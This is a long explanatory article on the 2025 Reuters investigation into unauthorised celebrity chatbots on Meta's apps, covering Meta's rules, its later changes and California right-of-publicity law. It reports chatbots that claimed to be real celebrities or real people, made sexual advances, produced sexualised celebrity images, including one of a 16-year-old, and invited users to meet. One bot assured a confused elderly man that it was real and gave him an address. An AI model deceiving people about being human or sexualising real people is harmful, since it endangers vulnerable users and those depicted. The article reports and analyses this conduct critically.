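# Meta's unauthorised celebrity chatbots and the August 2025 Reuters investigation

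## What Reuters found on Meta's apps

On 29 August 2025, Reuters reported that dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were using celebrities' names and likenesses without permission. The celebrities included Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez, Scarlett Johansson and Taylor Swift. Meta supplied the tool for building the chatbots. Users had made many of them, and a Meta employee had made at least three.

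Jeff Horwitz reported the story. Reprints ran it in full, including KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* and, in Australia, *Taken*. KSL's headline simplifies the findings. A Meta employee created some of the bots, but the company and its users both had a part in creating the rest.

### AI characters and AI Studio

An AI character is a chatbot on Meta's apps with a name, a picture and a personality. It differs from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Meta launched both in September 2023, when *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced the assistant and 28 characters. Celebrities played at least fourteen of the characters, under other names. Kendall Jenner was Billie, a "ride-or-die companion"; Tom Brady was Bru, who argued about sports; Naomi Osaka was Tamika, an anime fan. The celebrities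 had agreed to take part, and Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) put the reported fees for top creators as high as $5 million. Meta also promised that later AI versions of online creators would have to be "sanctioned by them and directly controlled by the creator."

The licensed personas lasted less than a year. The Information first reported in the summer of 2024 that Meta had scrapped them. The likely reason is that none had attracted a particularly big following, according to a passage from that report quoted in Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (2024). Futurism reported that the characters stayed up for a while with computer-generated faces instead of the celebrities'.

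AI Studio, Meta's tool for building AI characters and sharing them publicly, took their place. It had begun as the internal platform behind the 2023 characters. On 29 July 2024 Meta began opening it to the US public, promising that "anyone can create AI characters" (Meta, 2024). Celebrities had consented to the earlier characters by contract, but now anyone could type in a famous name, so keeping unauthorised likenesses off the apps depended on Meta's rules and how well the company enforced them.

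Meta was still willing to pay celebrities for permission. That same week, Shaw (2024) reported in *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* that the company was offering actors including Judi Dench and Awkwafina millions of dollars for the right to record and use their voices. The talks had repeatedly stalled because Meta wanted to use the voices for many purposes and the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits.

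Building a character took little skill. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) takes the builder through it:

- The builder picks a template or writes a description of who the character is and what it does. From this the software generates a name, a tagline and four candidate profile pictures, which may be photorealistic, and the builder can change any of them.
- The builder then writes instructions on how the character should behave, adds sample replies for it to mimic, and tries it out in a test chat.
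- Two capabilities are on by default. The character can generate images when a user asks for one, and it can remember details from earlier conversations.
- Finally the builder chooses an audience: only themselves, close friends, or everyone. A character meant for anyone but its builder goes into a review queue before it appears.

If Meta was still running the queue as the handbook describes it, each public celebrity character had passed some kind of review. Horwitz's story does not cover how any particular bot passed, or whether an employee's characters went through the same queue.

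In an update of 10 August 2026, Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit characters in AI Studio, though existing characters and chats would stay active. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) had already reported a worldwide pause on teenagers' access in January of that year.

### What the bots did

Before the Reuters investigation, NBC News had found user-made bots of Swift, Justin Bieber and others in AI Studio, according to Futurism. Builders often used slight misspellings and loose resemblances. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots* describes a "Taylor Swif" whose picture showed a brunette with a guitar. Meta removed the accounts that NBC pointed out, so it already knew of the general problem when Reuters began, but other characters resembling the same people stayed up.

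Over several weeks, a Reuters test user chatted with the bots, told at least one that he was single and asked for pictures. The bots often insisted that they were the real actor or singer. They routinely made sexual advances and often invited the test user to meet. The Swift bots invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and her tour bus, and one proposed writing "a love story" about him and "a certain blonde singer".

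When the test user asked for intimate pictures, the bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of those celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. A bot of the actor Walker Scobell, then 16, produced a lifelike shirtless image when the test user asked for a picture of him at the beach.

Many of the characters were labelled "parody", but others were not. Meta deleted about a dozen, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its report. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed the lingerie images on the company's failure to enforce its own policies.

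Reuters showed a representative of Hathaway some sexualised images of her that one user had made with Meta's tools and shared publicly. The representative said Hathaway knew of such images, from Meta and other AI platforms, and was considering a response. Representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez did not answer or declined to comment. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that stars already have stalkers, and that a chatbot that looks and talks like a star and claims to be that star could feed an obsession. Horwitz reports no case in which a celebrity bot had led to this, but the worry is reasonable given how readily the bots offered to meet users.

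### The employee's bots

Reuters found that a Meta employee who led product work in the company's generative AI division had made two "parody" bots of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. The employee had also made several invented characters, most of them with sexual themes, including a dominatrix, "Brother's Hot Best Friend", "Lisa @ The Library", and a "Roman Empire Simulator" in which the user could play an 18-year-old peasant girl sold into sexual slavery. Stone described the employee's bots as product testing. The employee declined to comment.

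Data displayed by the employee's chatbots showed that users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That figure covers all of the employee's bots, including the invented characters. Horwitz gives no breakdown, so the Swift and Hamilton bots may have drawn most of the traffic or very little of it. Several retellings attribute the figure to only some of the bots. The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* attributes all 10 million interactions to "three bots, including two of Swift", and Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services* attributes them to the celebrity bots. The figure also counts interactions, not people, so one frequent user could account for many of them.

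*Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry on the case kept by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, contains a smaller error. Its AI-generated summary says "Meta employees" created some of the bots, but Reuters identified one employee.

Meta took this person's bots down shortly after Reuters began testing them in August, so the test user had less time with them than with the other bots.

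### How far the evidence goes

Reuters's method was well suited to showing that a behaviour occurs. If a public chatbot claims to be Taylor Swift and suggests a meeting during a test, an ordinary user could have had the same conversation. Reuters repeated its chats over several weeks, so a one-off glitch is an unlikely explanation. Meta did not dispute the images, and Stone said its tools should not have made them.

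The method is much weaker at showing how common the behaviour was. The reporter used "often" and "routinely" to describe what he saw, but Reuters did not report how many bots it tested, how many chats it held, or in what share of them a bot claimed to be the real person. A tester who mentions being single and asks for intimate pictures is also testing the system's limits, and someone who asked a Swift bot about her albums might not have seen the same behaviour.

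Reuters found dozens of celebrity chatbots, but the true number was probably higher. Reuters described thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms that month, and a reporter can find only those their builders have made public. The story doesn't give enough information to estimate the total number of celebrity chatbots.

It is hard to judge how many people the bots fooled, because Reuters did not survey users. Some presumably knew they were playing with software and enjoyed it, particularly when the character was labelled a parody. The count of 10 million interactions does not show how many users believed they were talking to the celebrity. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots before the story ran, so other researchers could not repeat those chats.

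### The other Reuters stories of that month

Some evidence on deception comes from one of two earlier Reuters stories on Meta's chatbots, both published by Horwitz on 14 August. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce both in full. One revealed the company's internal standards for chatbot behaviour. The other was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused.

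Wongbandue had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot left over from the licensed programme. Meta had dropped Jenner's face but kept a version of the character, with a picture of another dark-haired woman and the same opening line. In a chat of only about a thousand words, the bot expressed romantic feelings and, when Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether it was real, assured him that it was. It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

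On the evening of 25 March 2025, over his family's objections, he set off for the train with a suitcase. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

There were signs that Billie was software, but they were not enough to alert a man in his condition. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, which the bot's first few texts pushed off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, but the profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

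His case shows that a Meta character's claim to be real could persuade a vulnerable person to leave the house. It does not show that the celebrity bots deceived anyone. By then Billie no longer had Jenner's face, and Meta told Reuters that the character "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters. They still offered themselves as love interests unless firmly rebuffed, often suggested meeting without any prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real people. Since characters with no famous name attached behaved this way, the flirting of the Swift and Johansson bots probably owed a good deal to the underlying system as well as to what their builders had typed in.

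In 2026 Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for their coverage of Meta. The six winning entries include both 14 August stories but not the one about celebrity chatbots. Most of the other entries are about fraudulent advertising.

Reuters found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would also produce pictures of celebrities in their underwear. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The comparison covered only images, and Reuters gave no figures showing which company's tool produced them more readily. Horwitz did see Meta's decision to fill its social networks with AI companions as setting it apart from its major competitors. Meta's characters appeared in the same apps, and often the same inboxes, that people use to talk to their friends.

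## Impersonation, parody and intimate images under Meta's rules

Meta had rules against much of what Reuters found. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, described them to Horwitz in the story that KSL reprinted:

- Meta let users generate images of public figures.
- Its policies were "intended to prohibit nude, intimate or sexually suggestive imagery" of them.
- Its tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities.
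- Its rules prohibited "direct impersonation".
- A celebrity character was acceptable as long as the company had labelled it a parody.

Horwitz's story does not define direct impersonation, so in practice the parody label had to distinguish acceptable celebrity characters from forbidden ones.

Earlier accounts of the AI Studio rules don't mention an exception for parody. When the tool opened to the public in 2024, its usage policy let users create an AI version only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. In early 2025 Futurism described a ban on impersonating real people unless they had been dead for more than 100 years. ARPU describes much the same rule, but with an exception for living people who consent. Meta may have added the parody exception later in 2025, or these short summaries may have left it out.

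Meta treated at least one Swift character as a violation in early 2025. NBC News found a bot named "Taylor Swif" that introduced itself as Taylor Swift at the start of its chats and had exchanged more than 2,000 messages with Instagram users. Meta removed the bot and told NBC that it was improving its detection measures. ARPU doesn't mention whether the bot carried a parody label.

It is also unclear who was supposed to attach the label. Horwitz paraphrases Stone as saying that the company attaches it, but Meta's 2024 handbook leaves the name and tagline to the builder and describes no step for marking a character as parody. If Meta was responsible, every unlabelled celebrity bot was partly an oversight by its own reviewers.

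### Three bots under these rules

By Stone's account, a Swift bot labelled as parody could present itself as Swift. It could also flirt with adults, within limits. In 2024 a Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company did not permit AIs "with overly sexual attributes". That limit was loose. The publication's reporter had just coaxed a user-made "vampire boyfriend" into a scene they rated as perhaps "steamy PG-13 erotica". A labelled Swift bot could therefore flirt a good deal without clearly breaking a rule, but producing a picture of Swift in lingerie would clearly break one.

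Bots that claimed to be the star, with no parody label to excuse them, are an easier case because claiming to be a living person is about the most direct form of impersonation. They should not have been public, and Meta either missed them in review or let them through.

The bot of the 16-year-old actor broke the rule on pictures, and would have done so even if the picture had been fully clothed, because Stone ruled out any picture of a child celebrity. He did not tell Reuters whether a character based on a child celebrity was allowed, and Horwitz does not report whether this one had a parody label. Stone's rules, read literally, might have allowed a character that was labelled as parody and never showed the actor. Such a character would be hard to make in AI Studio, where every character has a profile picture and can generate images by default. A ban on characters based on real children would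 have been simpler and safer.

### Whether a label makes a parody

A parody imitates its target to comment on it, usually by exaggerating something recognisable. A Swift character that turned every question into a break-up song would parody her songwriting. Mere imitation uses a person's name, face and manner because people already find them appealing. Most of what Reuters described looks like mere imitation. The "love story" line from one of the "parody" Swift bots played on the title of a Swift song, but it was flirtatious, and it is hard to find any comment on her in it.

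Adding the word "parody" to a profile doesn't add the commentary that the character lacks. The label can still warn users that the character is not the real person, but a bot that then insists it is the real person undermines the warning. Whether such a character would legally count as parody is a separate question.

Meta's rule has a reasonable defence. Nearly everyone who opens a chat with a labelled Swift bot presumably knows that Taylor Swift isn't typing. They treat "I'm Taylor" as part of a game, as audiences do with an Elvis impersonator, and a bot that kept denying it was Swift would spoil the game. Reviewers can also check labels quickly across thousands of characters, whereas deciding whether each character has a satirical point would be slow, and reviewers would disagree.

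This is probably right about most users, but it doesn't help the ones who are unsure. An Elvis impersonator can step out of the role and say no if a confused fan asks whether he is really Elvis. The Meta characters that Reuters tested often said they were real. When Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef, asked "Big sis Billie" whether it was real, he meant the question, but the bot answered as though he were playing along. His daughter Julie told Reuters that he would probably have stopped believing a woman was waiting for him if the bot had not claimed to be real.

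A chatbot could stay in character most of the time and still answer truthfully when sincerely asked whether it is a person. Some states require repeated notices instead. By the time of Wongbandue's story, New York required chatbots to disclose that they were not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Repeating the notice helps when the first one scrolls off the screen, but a bot can still contradict it a minute later.

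The parody-label defence also addresses only deception. The sexualised pictures of Anne Hathaway were a different kind of harm, because a label doesn't stop people from sharing such a picture when they know it is fake.

### The internal standards

Meta's internal standards, which Reuters had revealed on 14 August, support Stone's explanation that the lingerie images came from failed enforcement, but not the same explanation for the bots' claims to be real people.

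"GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's generative AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, and Stone confirmed that it was authentic. Its examples showed what the products were allowed to produce, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

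One part of the document covered images of public figures and used Taylor Swift as its example for handling sexualised requests. The tool was to refuse outright any requests for pictures of her naked or with exaggerated breasts. If a user asked for her topless with her hands covering her chest, the tool could instead generate a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The document showed a sample fish picture as acceptable, beside a topless picture marked "unacceptable".

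The people training Meta's image tools had written instructions not to produce sexualised pictures of Swift, but the tools still produced pictures of female celebrities in lingerie, which fits Stone's account. However, the examples Reuters published concern nudity and body shape, while the test user received pictures of celebrities in lingerie and bathtubs. If the standards had no entry for such pictures, trainers may have been applying a narrower ban than the one on "sexually suggestive" images that Stone described.

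The standards were much more permissive about false statements. Meta AI could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the information was untrue. The parody exception follows similar reasoning, allowing a false presentation of a real person if it carries a notice. The standards did not allow sexualised images of Swift, even with a disclaimer.

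Reuters found no restriction in the document on bots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. A bot that claimed to be Taylor Swift and invited the test user to Nashville may have broken AI Studio's rule against impersonation, but a contractor checking its replies against the standards would have found nothing to mark as wrong. Meta needed a rule about what a character may claim to be, applied both when training the underlying system and when reviewing what users had built, because stricter enforcement of the existing standards could not have fixed this.

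Commercial pressure may help explain the gap. Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The account suggests that managers had little encouragement to add limits, though it doesn't show that anyone decided to let bots pose as celebrities.

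Most of the public reaction to the document concerned a different passage, which had made it acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it, and Stone called such material erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. The story prompted a US Senate investigation. Forty-four attorneys general also signed a letter warning Meta and other AI companies not to sexualise children. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, they wrote that conduct which would be unlawful for a human is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine."

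Both responses came before the celebrity story and concerned the treatment of children. Meta told Reuters that it had not changed the provisions allowing bots to give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults. The Swift and Johansson bots had depended on those provisions.

### Obsession and stalking

SAG-AFTRA is worried about stalkers, a small group of users against whom a parody label may be no safeguard. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's head, told Reuters that performers have a history with people "who are obsessive toward talent and of questionable mental state".

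A bot could make such people more dangerous. A star rarely answers an obsessed fan's letters, so the fan gets no new encouragement. A bot answers immediately, and the ones Reuters tested often flirted. AI Studio characters also remember earlier conversations, so the relationship can seem to develop. A fan who already believes that a celebrity loves them could take all this as confirmation, and might dismiss the word "parody" as a way of keeping the relationship secret.

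The bots' invitations also create a physical risk. The address Billie gave Wongbandue looks made up, but Swift's home and tour bus are real. Someone who believed the Swift bots' invitations could turn up there and endanger her or her staff, who had neither built the bots nor chatted with them.

There is still little evidence for this. The closest case is Wongbandue's, and he had no known fixation on a celebrity. Even so, Meta could have reduced the risk by stopping characters based on real people from proposing meetings, which would have affected ordinary users very little.

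### What Meta removed

Meta deleted the employee's bots soon after Reuters began testing them. It deleted about a dozen others, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

Deleting the unlabelled bots was consistent with the rules as he described them. Deleting the labelled ones is harder to explain if a label made a celebrity character acceptable. Those bots may have broken the rules on sexual content, or Meta may have decided the parody exception was not worth defending in public. It may also have wanted fewer of them online when the story ran. Without an explanation from Meta, the deletions can't be read as an admission that labelled characters broke its rules.

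Meta removed celebrity characters after journalists had begun looking at them, as it had in early 2025. After the NBC report, Futurism had remarked that deleting bots once journalists had found them was not very reassuring. Meta may have caught many others that no reporter saw, but it gave Reuters no figures.

### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta has announced a series of restrictions and parental tools since then, nearly all of them for teenagers:

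- In August 2025 it said that it was training its AIs to avoid certain topics with teenagers and direct them to expert resources. It also limited teenagers to a select group of AI characters for the time being.
- On 17 October 2025 it announced controls for parents. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, said that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what topics came up. Adam Mosseri runs Instagram and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer.
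- On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology suspected of being teenagers. Fortune (2026) noted that a trial in New Mexico, over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation, was due to begin days later. Meta gave no date for the characters' return.
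- In April 2026 parents in five countries gained a view of the topics their teenagers had raised with the Meta AI assistant over the previous week, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Alerts about conversations on suicide and self-harm followed in July, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported.
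- On 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

In August 2026, Meta reached a much larger settlement, also concerning minors, with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years. The terms listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) include daily time limits for under-18s, a block on the apps at night and stronger age checks, but nothing on AI characters or the use of real people's likenesses.

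These measures protect teenagers who use Meta's products, and the pause on characters is a substantial restriction, but they do little for the people the characters depict. Under the October plan, a parent could have blocked a Swift bot on a child's account, but Swift gained no new way to block it for everyone. The 16-year-old actor whose likeness a bot used was in much the same position, because keeping other teenagers away from that bot would not stop an adult from asking it for pictures.

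Meta came closest to changing its approach to likenesses in July 2026, after first making them easier to use. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a generated picture. Meta turned the feature on by default, so people who objected had to opt out.

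SAG-AFTRA urged its members to do so and called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature, saying that it had "missed the mark", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The reversal took three days, so Meta could act quickly on likenesses when enough people objected. But it did not announce a general rule on consent or change the parody exception for characters. Meta had launched the feature less than a year after the Reuters story, which suggests that the story had not persuaded it to ask people before using their likenesses.

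Meta may have tightened its internal rules without publishing them. Stone said in August 2025 that the company was revising the Content Risk Standards, and Meta declined to give Reuters the updated version. But none of the later announcements changes what an AI character may do with a real adult's name or face.

Meta ended character-building in AI Studio in August 2026, so people can no longer make new celebrity bots there. Meta said it wanted to focus on new experiences powered by Muse Spark, its newer AI technology. It is moving existing characters to its latest model infrastructure, so any unauthorised celebrity bots that survived the earlier removals can keep running. Their builders can no longer add a parody label to the name or tagline, because Meta also ended editing.

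## Whether the chatbots infringed the right of publicity

A celebrity character that complied with Meta's rules could still break the law. The main legal question is whether the bots infringed the right of publicity, a right under US state law to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness and other marks of identity. California's version matters most because many performers live in the state and most of the large social media companies have their headquarters there. Under that law, a celebrity could easily show that a bot used their identity without consent, and Meta's free-speech defence looks weak. But it would be hard to show that a free chatbot is a commercial use.

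### Dignity and commercial value

The right of publicity grew out of alarm about cameras. *Kodak to Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) traces it to "The Right to Privacy", an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. George Eastman's portable Kodak had made it easy to photograph people without their cooperation, and newspapers could spread the pictures across the country. Warren and Brandeis wanted the law to protect people's dignity as well as the money they could earn from their likenesses.

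Courts later treated the right mostly as an economic one. The US Supreme Court has directly addressed it only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), after a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. The Court ruled against the station, reasoning that nobody should get for free something of market value "for which he would normally pay".

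Meta's bots affected both the celebrities' commercial interests and their dignity. The company had reportedly paid celebrities to play its 2023 characters, so the likenesses used by the unauthorised bots had a market price. But a sexual advance made in Taylor Swift's name is also an affront to her, whatever fee she might have charged, and a right concerned mainly with money is poorly suited to addressing that harm.

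### What a celebrity would have to prove

California has two overlapping rights of publicity, and a celebrity can sue under both. The legislature enacted one in 1971, and the state's Supreme Court recognised the other, a common-law right, in 1979.

The statute, California's *Civil Code section 3344*, makes a person liable who:

- knowingly uses someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness;
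- does so "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell products or services;
- lacks that person's prior consent, or a parent's or guardian's consent if the person is a minor; and
- injures the person as a result.

California's common-law claim requires less than the statutory one. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), the state's Court of Appeal said the plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent and to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that injury resulted. The statute also requires that the use was knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose.

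A plaintiff who wins under the statute receives the greater of $750 or their actual damages, plus any profits from the use that those damages don't already cover. To establish those profits, the plaintiff has to prove only the gross revenue from the use, and the defendant must prove its expenses. Punitive damages are possible, and the winning side recovers its legal fees. The $750 minimum would be negligible for Swift, so a substantial award would depend on the licence fee she could have charged or on what Meta earned.

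### Identity and consent

Most of the bots Reuters described used a star's name and picture, and many claimed to be that star. The statute's list of names, voices and likenesses less clearly covers loose resemblances, like the brunette "Taylor Swif". The common law is broader. According to the *California* entry in the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman's Right of Publicity Roadmap, federal courts have read it to cover any use that evokes a person's identity. A bot that introduced itself as Taylor Swift surely evokes her identity.

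Reuters reported that the celebrities had not given permission. For the bot of the 16-year-old actor, Meta or the builder would have needed consent from a parent or guardian.

### Whether a free chatbot brings commercial advantage

Horwitz's story does not mention any charge for using the bots or any product they promoted. Meta makes its money from advertising across its apps, so a celebrity would have to argue that drawing people to a service funded by advertising is enough to count as commercial use.

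The closest precedent favours Meta. Jason Cross, a country-rap artist who performs as Mikel Knight, sued Facebook over pages that other people had created to criticise his business practices. Cross argued that Facebook had shown advertisements beside some of these pages, and a trial judge let his publicity claims proceed. In a brief to the appeal court, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that under the judge's reasoning every depiction of a real person on social media could support a lawsuit (EFF, 2017).

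The Court of Appeal rejected the claims. Users had made the pages, none of the advertisements used Knight's name or face, and running unrelated advertisements beside someone else's use of his identity was not a commercial use by Facebook. Under section 3344, a use likewise does not require consent "solely because" the material around it carries paid advertising. Advertisements elsewhere on Instagram would probably not make a Swift bot an advertising use.

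The cases still differ. Knight's critics were writing about him, whereas a Swift bot simulates spending time with her. Facebook only hosted the critics' pages, but Meta's software generated the bots' replies and pictures. Goldman (2017), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Failure to Remove User Pages*, thought the court had reached the right result but called publicity law "a doctrinal mess" and doubted that later courts would do the same. Goldman had this doubt despite having joined EFF's brief in support of Facebook.

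A more recent case involved Reface, an AI app that lets users put their own faces on celebrities' bodies in clips. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the app's maker. The free version stamped each clip "made with reface app", and users could pay $5.99 for a week without the watermark. In *Kyland Young v. Neocortext, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the claim go ahead because Young had plausibly alleged that the watermarked clips advertised the paid subscription. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

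Giving something away can therefore be a commercial use when it leads people to buy something. Meta's bots led people to spend more time on its apps, which is a less direct benefit. The benefit was also much less direct than that from the "Sponsored Stories" in the 2011 case summarised in LexPlug's *Fraley v. Facebook, Inc.*, in which Facebook had turned its members' names and likenesses into paid endorsements.

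A better argument under the statute is that the bot was itself the product. In 1984 the legislature added the words "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", and the California Supreme Court's *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001) confirmed that these words cover goods that carry a likeness but advertise nothing. *Cross* does not rule this out, because the Court of Appeal omitted those words when it quoted the statute, and its reasoning dealt with advertising.

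No case described here settles whether a free chatbot counts as a product. *Comedy III* concerned T-shirts and prints, which the judges stressed were tangible things made for sale. This chatbot isn't tangible, and Meta wasn't selling it. Plaintiffs have brought section 3344 claims over software, including a video game and Reface, but people paid for the game and could pay for Reface.

Celebrities have a better chance under the common law, which doesn't require the advantage to be commercial. Popular characters help Meta by keeping people on its apps, and the company valued them enough to pay for licensed versions. But the judges in *Cross* rejected both the common-law and statutory claims, finding no legally recognised benefit to Facebook. To avoid the same result, Swift would need evidence that her name attracted users. Meta's records might contain it, if they showed that users spent longer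 with Swift bots than with similar invented characters. The count of 10 million interactions can't show this because it includes both kinds of bot.

### Transformative use

Even if a celebrity proved all this, Meta could still rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. California courts balance free speech against the right of publicity by asking whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds enough new expression to be more than an imitation of the person.

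The test comes from *Comedy III*, a case about an artist, Gary Saderup, who sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether a celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In close cases judges can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing was skilful but literal. The judgment awarded $75,000 in damages, equal to his profits, and $150,000 in legal fees.

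Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result. A comic book had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into the "Autumn brothers", villains who were half human and half worm. The court found the comics transformative and noted that fans who wanted pictures of the Winters would have found them a poor substitute. The musicians had argued that the comics were not technically a parody of them, but the court considered this irrelevant because a work can be transformative without being a parody. Meta's parody label therefore does not make a bot transformative if it is otherwise a plain imitation.

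Of the works in these cases, video games are the most similar to chatbots. In *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc.* (2011), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the rock band No Doubt had licensed its members' likenesses for the game *Band Hero*. The band then learned that players could make its avatars perform songs it would never have chosen. Players could also make the lead singer, Gwen Stefani, sing in a male voice, or have the band play in outer space. Activision argued that these features made the avatars transformative. The court disagreed because the avatars were exact copies of the musicians and still performed rock songs, which was what had made the band famous.

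An earlier game had passed the test. Kierin Kirby, the singer of Deee-Lite, sued Sega over Ulala, a 25th-century reporter who looked somewhat like Kirby and had a catchphrase similar to hers. Sega won because Ulala differed from Kirby in build, main hairstyle, dance moves, job and setting.

The Ninth Circuit took an approach similar to that in *No Doubt* in *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013). Electronic Arts had reproduced college football players' physical characteristics in a game and shown them playing football. The court refused to accept the transformative-use defence as a matter of law. It relied on that decision in the Reface case, where the clips showed Young in the roles he was known for.

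The results are hard to predict. According to vLex's *California Superior Court Finds Use Of Likeness Of Former Panamanian Dictator*, *Keller* suggests that courts should consider only how much the likeness itself has changed. Yet the article also reports that a California trial court found the following year that Activision's use of the former dictator Manuel Noriega in a game was transformative.

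### Lemley's view and the best reply to it

California makes an exception to the right of publicity for work that is entirely new. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who studies generative AI, told Reuters that this "doesn't seem to be true here" because the bots simply use the stars' images.

Meta could answer that a T-shirt shows everyone the same picture, while a Swift bot generates new dialogue for each user, who helps to shape the story. Courts treat video games as fully protected expression, and *Comedy III* extends protection to both fictional and vulgar portrayals. Meta could add that Swift is famous for her songs, so a romantic role play is further from her career than No Doubt's avatars were from the band's.

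That argument would probably succeed for a bot that cast Swift as a detective in 1920s Chicago, but it is less convincing for the bots Reuters described. *Comedy III* requires expression of something other than the celebrity's likeness, and new lines add little if their purpose is to sound like the celebrity. The court in that case discussed an Elvis impersonator whose show an earlier court had considered mostly imitation, with little creative content. The Swift bots similarly relied on her tour bus, her Nashville home and the title of one of her songs. Without those details and her name, they would be little more than generic flirtatious chatbots, several of which the employee had also made.

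Meta faces a further problem because the test depends on whether a work has become "primarily the defendant's own expression", and it is unclear whose expression a chatbot's reply is. The trial judge in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* treated Reface's users, not the company, as the people exercising free speech when they made new images. In a chat with a Swift bot, the builder has written some instructions, the user writes half the conversation and a language model generates the rest. None of the cases above involved a language model, so a court would have to decide how much of the chat counts as the defendant's own expression. Lemley's view is still the more persuasive for these bots.

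### The employee's labelled Swift bot

The table applies each element to one of the "parody" Swift bots that the Meta employee made.

| Element | The facts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of identity | The bot used Swift's name and impersonated her | Proved |
| Knowledge (statute only) | Its maker chose Swift deliberately | Proved |
| Consent | Reuters reported that Swift had given none | No consent |
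| Product or advertising (statute only) | Users paid nothing, but the bot was itself the thing on offer | Uncertain |
| Advantage (common law) | Meta tested a product with it and kept users' attention | Probably proved |
| Injury | Swift lost a possible licence fee, and the bot made sexual advances in her name | Probably proved |
| Transformative use | The dialogue was new, but it imitated Swift | Defence probably fails |

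Meta's explanation that the employee was testing products does not rule out a commercial purpose, because testing gives a company an advantage by helping it develop what it offers, and this test took place in public. The label would help Meta if Swift claimed that the bot falsely implied her endorsement. It would help less against the product argument, since Saderup lost even though his T-shirts implied no endorsement.

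On these facts, Swift would probably win under the common law, while the statutory claim could go either way. Damages are harder to predict. Meta would presumably argue that one free chatbot had earned it almost nothing, and Swift would point to what Meta had paid other celebrities.

### A user's unlabelled bot and the Hathaway images

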